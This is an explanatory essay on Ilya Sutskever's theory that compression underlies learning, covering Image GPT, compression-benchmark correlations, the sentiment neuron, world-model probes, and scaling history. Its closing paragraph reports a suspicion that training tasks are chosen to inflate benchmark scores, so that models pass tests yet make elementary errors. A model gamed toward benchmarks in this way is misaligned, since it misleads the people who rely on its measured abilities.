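Sutskever said that his theory applied to the GPT models but that one could explain their behaviour without it. For example, a model that has learned the distribution of text on the internet will continue a pattern in its prompt because documents with repeating patterns usually go on repeating them. He wanted a more direct test in another domain, images, and chose Image GPT, a 2020 OpenAI project that he called an expensive proof of concept.

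Mark Chen, Alec Radford and colleagues, including Sutskever, described the project in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*. They shrank each image to between 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 pixels, reduced its colours to a palette of 512, and laid the pixels out row by row as a sequence. A transformer then learned to predict each pixel from those before it. They trained four such models, with 76 million, 455 million, 1.4 billion and 6.8 billion parameters.

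The researchers tested the models with linear probes and with fine-tuning. A linear probe fits a linear classifier to the network's internal activations and leaves the network unchanged. Fine-tuning continues training on labelled images and can change every weight. ImageNet, with a thousand categories, is much harder than CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Test | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Linear probe | 1.4 billion parameters | 96.3% |
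| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning | 1.4 billion parameters | 99.0% |
| ImageNet | Linear probe | 1.4 billion parameters, 48 by 48 pixels | 65.2% |
| ImageNet | Linear probe | 6.8 billion parameters, 64 by 64 pixels | 68.7% |
| ImageNet | Linear probe on several layers | 6.8 billion parameters, 64 by 64 pixels | 72.0% |
| ImageNet | Fine-tuning | 1.4 billion parameters, 48 by 48 pixels | 72.6% |

The 99% that Sutskever cited in the talk thus came after fine-tuning on the CIFAR-10 labels. On ImageNet, the best comparable method of the time, SimCLR, reached 76.5% with a linear probe and a much smaller network than Image GPT's. Sutskever acknowledged that Image GPT had not fully closed the gap and attributed this to computing power, since the competing methods used larger images.

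Linear probe accuracy rose as pixel prediction improved, which is what Sutskever wanted to show. But the paper also reports that when two models had the same prediction loss, the larger one had better probe accuracy. The code length for the pixels therefore did not determine how useful the internal representation was. This fits the complaint in the 2016 paper on lossy autoencoders that models can fit data equally well but represent it differently.

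Linear probes are also an awkward test of this theory because, as Sutskever admitted, it does not explain why they work. He said only that the reason "must be deep and profound". Next-pixel prediction produced better linear representations than BERT, which hides some of the input and predicts it from the rest. His guess was that a hidden pixel with context on both sides is often easy to fill in from its neighbours, while predicting the next pixel sometimes requires the overall layout of the image, for instance at the start of a new row. According to the notes in *Ilya Sutskever*, diffusion models, which learn to remove noise, should have worse linear representations for the same reason.

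The paper's comparison suggests that BERT had learned much of the same information as next-pixel prediction, but in a less accessible form. BERT's linear probes were about 6 percentage points worse on ImageNet, but after fine-tuning it scored 66.5%, against 66.3% for next-pixel prediction at the same resolution. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned scores were 98.6% for BERT and 99.0% for next-pixel prediction.

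Later work has extended the approach, usually with changes. In 2024 Alaaeldin El-Nouby and colleagues at Apple trained a network with 7 billion parameters on 2 billion images and reached 84.0% accuracy on ImageNet without changing the pretrained weights. Their network predicted square patches instead of single pixels, and their classifier was more elaborate than a linear probe. As the network got better at its training objective, it also got better at other tasks, as Image GPT had.

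Xinchen Yan and colleagues at Google returned to modelling images pixel by pixel in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025). For 32-by-32-pixel images, they found that the best way to use extra computing power depended on the goal. Training data had to grow three to five times faster for the best generated images than for the best classification. They concluded that computing power was the main bottleneck and forecast that pixel-by-pixel modelling would become feasible within five years. The difference between the two goals is a problem for anyone who treats pixel loss as a measure of progress on every task, but not for the theory of an ideal compressor, which does not have to allocate limited computing power.

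### Compression and benchmark scores

For text, the best-known evidence is *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) by Yuzhen Huang and colleagues. They measured how well about 30 public language models compressed text from outside their training data, and compared this with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of about −0.95 between bits per character and scores, so compression accounted for about 90% of the variation between models. This does not show that better compression caused the better scores, because models with more parameters and more training data tend to do better at both.

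A model's compression score also depends on the text used to test it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, tested 14 models on material from 83 months between 2017 and 2023. Meta's LLaMA and Llama-2 compressed BBC news about equally well up to the start of 2020. LLaMA then became much worse, as its training data came mostly from 2020 or earlier, and Llama-2 declined sharply after its cutoff in September 2022. A score on old text can therefore partly reflect what a model has already seen. Context size and the way a model splits text into tokens also made a large difference to the scores.

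None of the models that Li and colleagues tested compressed images or audio well. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, had reported better results. Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, compressed image patches to 43.4% of their size and speech to 16.4%, beating the specialised formats PNG and FLAC. Those figures exclude Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, which would have taken up many times more space than the compression saved.

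More recent studies of individual tasks find a looser connection. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found predictable improvement in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment, such as a different validation dataset, could change the trend completely. An average over 12 benchmarks can hide this kind of variation.

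Jacob Springer and colleagues found a more direct counterexample in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). They compared two versions of the open language model OLMo-1B, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. The extra pretraining improved the base model, but after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the longer-trained version scored more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. They attributed this to its weights having become more sensitive to change. Better compression of X had made the network harder to adapt to Y, which would not happen with an ideal compressor.

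## Prediction as understanding and the expectation that scaling would work

Sutskever's public case for language models went further than his theory of compression. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality" behind that token. He argued that the statistics of text result from the people and events that produced it, so a network that compresses those statistics well must work out what produced them, including people's thoughts, feelings and ideas.

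Sutskever's best-known example comes from his interview with Jensen Huang the day after GPT-4's release. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, he describes a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the culprit, and the next word is the name. He used the example to explain why GPT-4, which predicted the next word more accurately than the model before it, also understood more. He called text "a projection of the world", a remark that also appears in NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023). Even facts about colour leak into text, he said, so a network that has never seen an image can still learn that red is closer to orange than to blue.

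The theorem about joint compression covers only how many bits a method needs. To connect compression to understanding, Sutskever adds the premise that predicting text well requires a model of whatever produced it. A limited version of this premise is certainly true. A perfect predictor gives every possible next word its true probability, so it must distinguish any two passages with different likely continuations. But it can ignore any fact about the world that doesn't affect the text, and real networks are not perfect predictors.

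### What solving the murder is worth

Suppose the novel has ten suspects and a network assigns each the same probability of being the culprit. Identifying the culprit with certainty would shorten the encoding of the name by log₂ 10 bits, or about 3.3. If the whole novel takes 100,000 bits to encode, that is about 0.003% of the total.

Even this small share is an overestimate. An OpenAI network from 2017 needed 1.12 bits per character for product reviews. At that rate, 100,000 bits would cover about 89,000 characters, closer to a novella than a novel. A novel of 450,000 characters would take about 500,000 bits, and the saving would be 0.0007%.

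A network that was 1% better at predicting ordinary prose would save 1,000 bits on the shorter book, even if it never identified a murderer. That is about 300 times the 3.3 bits it would save by predicting the murderer's name with certainty. It could also save most of those 3.3 bits without following the clues. If knowing the conventions of the genre raised the probability it gave the right name from 1/10 to 1/2, it would save 2.3 bits.

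Training still rewards understanding. If a network gives the culprit's name a probability of 1/10, its loss on that word is the same as on any other word it rates at 1/10, and SGD adjusts the parameters in response. Following the plot also helps the network predict earlier passages, such as the culprit's lies, and it can use the same skill in other books. If the ability to follow clues took a million bits to describe, better predictions would save that many bits after about 300,000 such names. An ideal compressor would therefore learn to identify culprits if it had enough detective fiction, but this would barely lower the average loss.

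### The sentiment neuron

Some concepts affect the text much more often. Whether a product review is favourable influences its wording throughout, so a network has many chances to benefit from tracking it. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews containing 38 billion characters. The average review was about 460 characters long and took about 520 bits to encode at the network's final loss. If knowing the sentiment saved 5 bits per review (an invented figure), it would shorten the encoding by about 1%.

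The network was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with 4,096 units. Its only task was to predict the next character, and training took a month on four graphics processors. The researchers then fitted a linear probe using labelled sentences from film reviews. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard test, the probe reached 91.8%. The previous best was 90.2%, from an ensemble of 30 models.

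It also needed very few labels. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), 11 labelled examples were enough to match one earlier system that had used all 6,920, and 232 to match the best. Most of the information about sentiment was in a single unit. On a separate set of film reviews, a threshold on that unit alone gave 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote favourable or hostile reviews, so the unit affected its predictions.

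This is close to what Sutskever later meant by X helping with Y, but the researchers had picked an X that resembled their Y. On Yelp reviews, which are about businesses, the network reached 95.2% accuracy, slightly below the 95.6% of a linear classifier that used short word sequences. It gained little more than a percentage point there as the number of labels increased ten-thousandfold. It was also worse than earlier systems at judging whether two sentences were related in meaning.

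Sutskever told Huang that the result validated the idea that good prediction discovers the secrets in data. The researchers sounded less sure in 2017. Radford and colleagues wrote that objectives such as density estimation do not directly encourage useful representations, and that it was not clear whether predicting characters would produce high-level ones. OpenAI said it was "very surprised" to find an interpretable feature. The researchers don't seem to have relied much on any theory that predicted the result.

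### Othello boards and planetary orbits

Board games allow a stricter test because researchers know the exact board position behind each sequence of moves. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules, yet *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that over 99% of its moves were legal. Li and colleagues used a small nonlinear network to read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activations.

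That left open whether the small network had computed the board state itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Neel Nanda and colleagues resolved this by showing that a linear probe could recover the board once they described the squares as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of to black or white. Changing the activations along the probe's directions also changed the moves the network predicted, so the network was using its representation of the board.

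The same survey describes evidence from ordinary language models. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could recover the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical events from Llama-2. When another model wrote a rhyming couplet, it activated features for possible rhyme words before it began the second line, so a network trained to predict the next word can evidently plan further ahead.

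These results show that prediction can produce a model of the world, but Sutskever claims that good prediction requires one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this claim with planetary orbits. They simulated 10 million sequences of orbits under Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position on new solar systems.

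They then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. This should be easy for a network that has learned Newtonian mechanics, since the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them, but the fine-tuned network's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted these predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula contained only the cosine of the cosine of a mass-dependent term and left out distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities.

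Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned game-playing networks to output the full Othello board. The boards often contained mistakes but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true boards, so the networks had recovered enough of the state to predict the next move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes part of this weakness to the training signal from the next move itself, which favours features that matter for that move. Othello-GPT also learns about squares that do not matter for the next move, because information computed at one move can help with later ones and the same weights are used at every position in the sequence.

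The orbit result has an explanation that is less damaging to Sutskever. The simulation left out the forces between planets, so each orbit was an ellipse, and one can predict an ellipse without knowing why the planet follows it. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, as Vafa's team had done, made it hard for the network to learn which positions were close together. They switched to continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training. Their network represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well when given 100 earlier positions, and the reverse when given only two.

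The network with the longer context made better predictions. Kepler's ellipses are real structure, so this is consistent with the idea that learning to predict well means learning something true about the world. But the network learned the regularity that best served the prediction task, and that regularity is of little use for calculating forces. The compression theory gives no reason to expect Newton's law to emerge from orbits alone. It would give more reason to expect this if Y contained data about forces, or if X also included data about falling objects and tides.

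### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, objected on Patel's podcast in September 2025 that a language model predicts what a person would say rather than what will happen. In his view, the people who wrote the text had models of the world, and the network imitates those people. He said it also has no goal, so it gets no feedback from the world on whether what it said was right, and it does not learn from unexpected events.

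One reply is that many texts record what happened. To predict the score in a match report or the output printed below a computer program, a network has to predict how the match went or what the program does. Sutskever had given another reply two years earlier, when Patel asked whether next-token prediction could surpass human performance. He said that a good enough predictor has learned what makes people behave as they do. In his view, one could then ask it what a person with far greater insight would do, even if no such person exists, and it might extrapolate correctly.

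The second reply goes beyond what compression can support. No such person wrote any of the training data, so training never scores the network's guess about what that person would write. Two networks could have the same loss on every existing text and still extrapolate completely differently. Sutskever himself has also given some support to Sutton's point about goals. He told Huang that pretraining does not specify the behaviour developers want and that a second stage of training has to do this.

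### From the sentiment neuron to GPT-4.5

The link between the sentiment neuron and the GPT models is well supported. Sutskever calls the sentiment neuron the precursor to GPT-1 in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* and says that it influenced OpenAI's thinking. He credits Alec Radford with many of the advances. Radford and Sutskever also co-wrote the papers on GPT-1 (2018) and GPT-2 (2019).

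The GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, contains an argument that resembles joint compression. Text on the internet includes examples of tasks, such as a French sentence followed by its English translation. Learning the task means predicting part of a text, so a network that predicts all text as well as possible also performs the task as well as possible. Radford and his co-authors noted that this sidesteps the concern in Sutskever's 2015 paper that density modelling takes no account of the tasks one cares about. They wrote that the remaining problem was whether anyone could optimise the objective well enough in practice. The argument does not need Kolmogorov complexity or code lengths, and like the theorem it holds exactly only at the optimum.

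In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that log loss fell smoothly as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power. With enough data, ten times as many parameters reduced the loss by about 16%. Sutskever was not an author, and the laws were fitted to measured curves. They could be used to predict a model's loss, but not its abilities. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability, as the detective novel example would also suggest.

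OpenAI was still describing its progress in these terms five years later. Its *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) credits the model's better pattern recognition and creative insights to "scaling unsupervised learning". In a company video about the model's training, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the researcher Daniel Selsam why this kind of learning works. Selsam immediately answered "compression", according to hvblog's *Language Models and Multiverse* (2025), which apparently misreports the question as being about supervised learning. He then called Solomonoff induction the ideal form of intelligence. Deciphr AI's machine-generated notes, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, describe pretraining as a search for the shortest program that explains the data.

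According to the same notes, the discussion also covered why larger models keep improving. The explanation was that the relevant concepts are sparse in the world's data and their frequency follows a power law, so a network would learn common concepts such as sentiment early and need far more data and capacity for each rarer one. This fits the difference between the sentiment neuron and the detective novel, although a power law in loss could have other causes.

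Selsam's answer shows that a researcher at OpenAI agreed with Sutskever in 2025, but not that Sutskever's theory led OpenAI to build large models. Selsam could have taken the idea from Solomonoff, whom he mentioned, and by then Sutskever had given his talk in public and left the company. The main evidence for influence is the sentiment neuron, and even the claim that the theory led to that experiment depends on what Sutskever said in 2023.

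Sutskever also had reasons to expect scale to work that did not involve compression. He told Huang that he had "a very strong belief that bigger is better" and that the open question was what to use scale for. He had formed that belief before OpenAI existed. About two years before AlexNet, he concluded that, in supervised learning, a large, deep network could represent a good solution to a hard task and that enough labelled data and computing power would find it.

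Sutskever recalled that his team saw the transformer's value immediately and used it to train GPT-1. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, names transformers, scaled pretraining and reasoning as the three foundations of general AI. Altman's recollection makes the early work sound less planned. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, he lists a video game and a robot hand among the company's early bets and says that "one person, and then eventually a team" became excited about unsupervised learning and language models.

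Most plausibly, compression gave Sutskever a reason to take next-token prediction seriously when few others did. He told Huang that the hard part had been seeing why anyone should bother with it. Once the transformer and the scaling curves were available, a company could justify larger models without believing anything about Kolmogorov complexity.

### Sutskever's later views

At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Sutskever said, "Pre-training as we know it will end." His reason, as Bell summarises it in *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It*, was that there is only one internet and the data is not growing. This was less of a reversal than it sounded, because he had already said in the 2023 interview with Patel that the data would run out at some point and that the existing approach was probably not quite the final form of general AI.

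He went further in November 2025, in his interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He said the more fundamental problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". As an example, he described a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He also said that a fifteen-year-old, who has seen only a tiny fraction of a model's training data, knows much less than the model but knows it more deeply.

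Evolution might explain why people quickly learn to see and move, since our ancestors needed both skills for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and Sutskever thought these were too recent for evolution to be a good explanation. This suggested to him that people simply have a better learning method. He said he had opinions about what it was but could not discuss them.

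Running out of data doesn't contradict the compression theory. Under the theory, an ideal compressor gets all the help that X contains for Y, so if X stops growing, that help does too. Poor generalisation is a bigger problem, though not for the theorem. If people can learn to program from much less text and practice than today's networks need, a much better learner is possible, and the networks' regret on such tasks is large. The comparison isn't exact, because people also learn from what they see and do. But it counts against Sutskever's 2023 suggestion that a large network trained with SGD is a good approximation to the ideal compressor, and against any forecast that scaling alone will make networks generalise as well as people.

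Sutskever has kept the underlying view, and in the 2025 interview he still described pretraining data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". Selsam's colleagues had meanwhile reached a similar view of the obstacle. Deciphr AI quotes one speaker in the GPT-4.5 video as saying that the transformer uses data very productively but that "there's a ceiling to how deep of an insight it can gain".

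News about Sutskever in 2026 has been about Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company he co-founded after leaving OpenAI. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that SSI was getting new computing hardware. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) said that the company had raised $7 billion and might soon present a product. Neither report shows whether he has found the better learning method. In 2025 he said that SSI had enough computing power to test its ideas, but added that more helps in building the best possible system.

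The success of today's strongest models can't settle the question either, because developers also train them with reinforcement learning. Sutskever told Patel that, judging by posts on Twitter, companies were by then using more computing power for it than for pretraining. He suspected that they often chose training tasks to improve benchmark scores, which could explain why models did so well on tests and still made elementary mistakes. A higher score may therefore come from better prediction, from training on similar problems, or from both. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give the same reinforcement learning to base models that differ only in how well they predict text.
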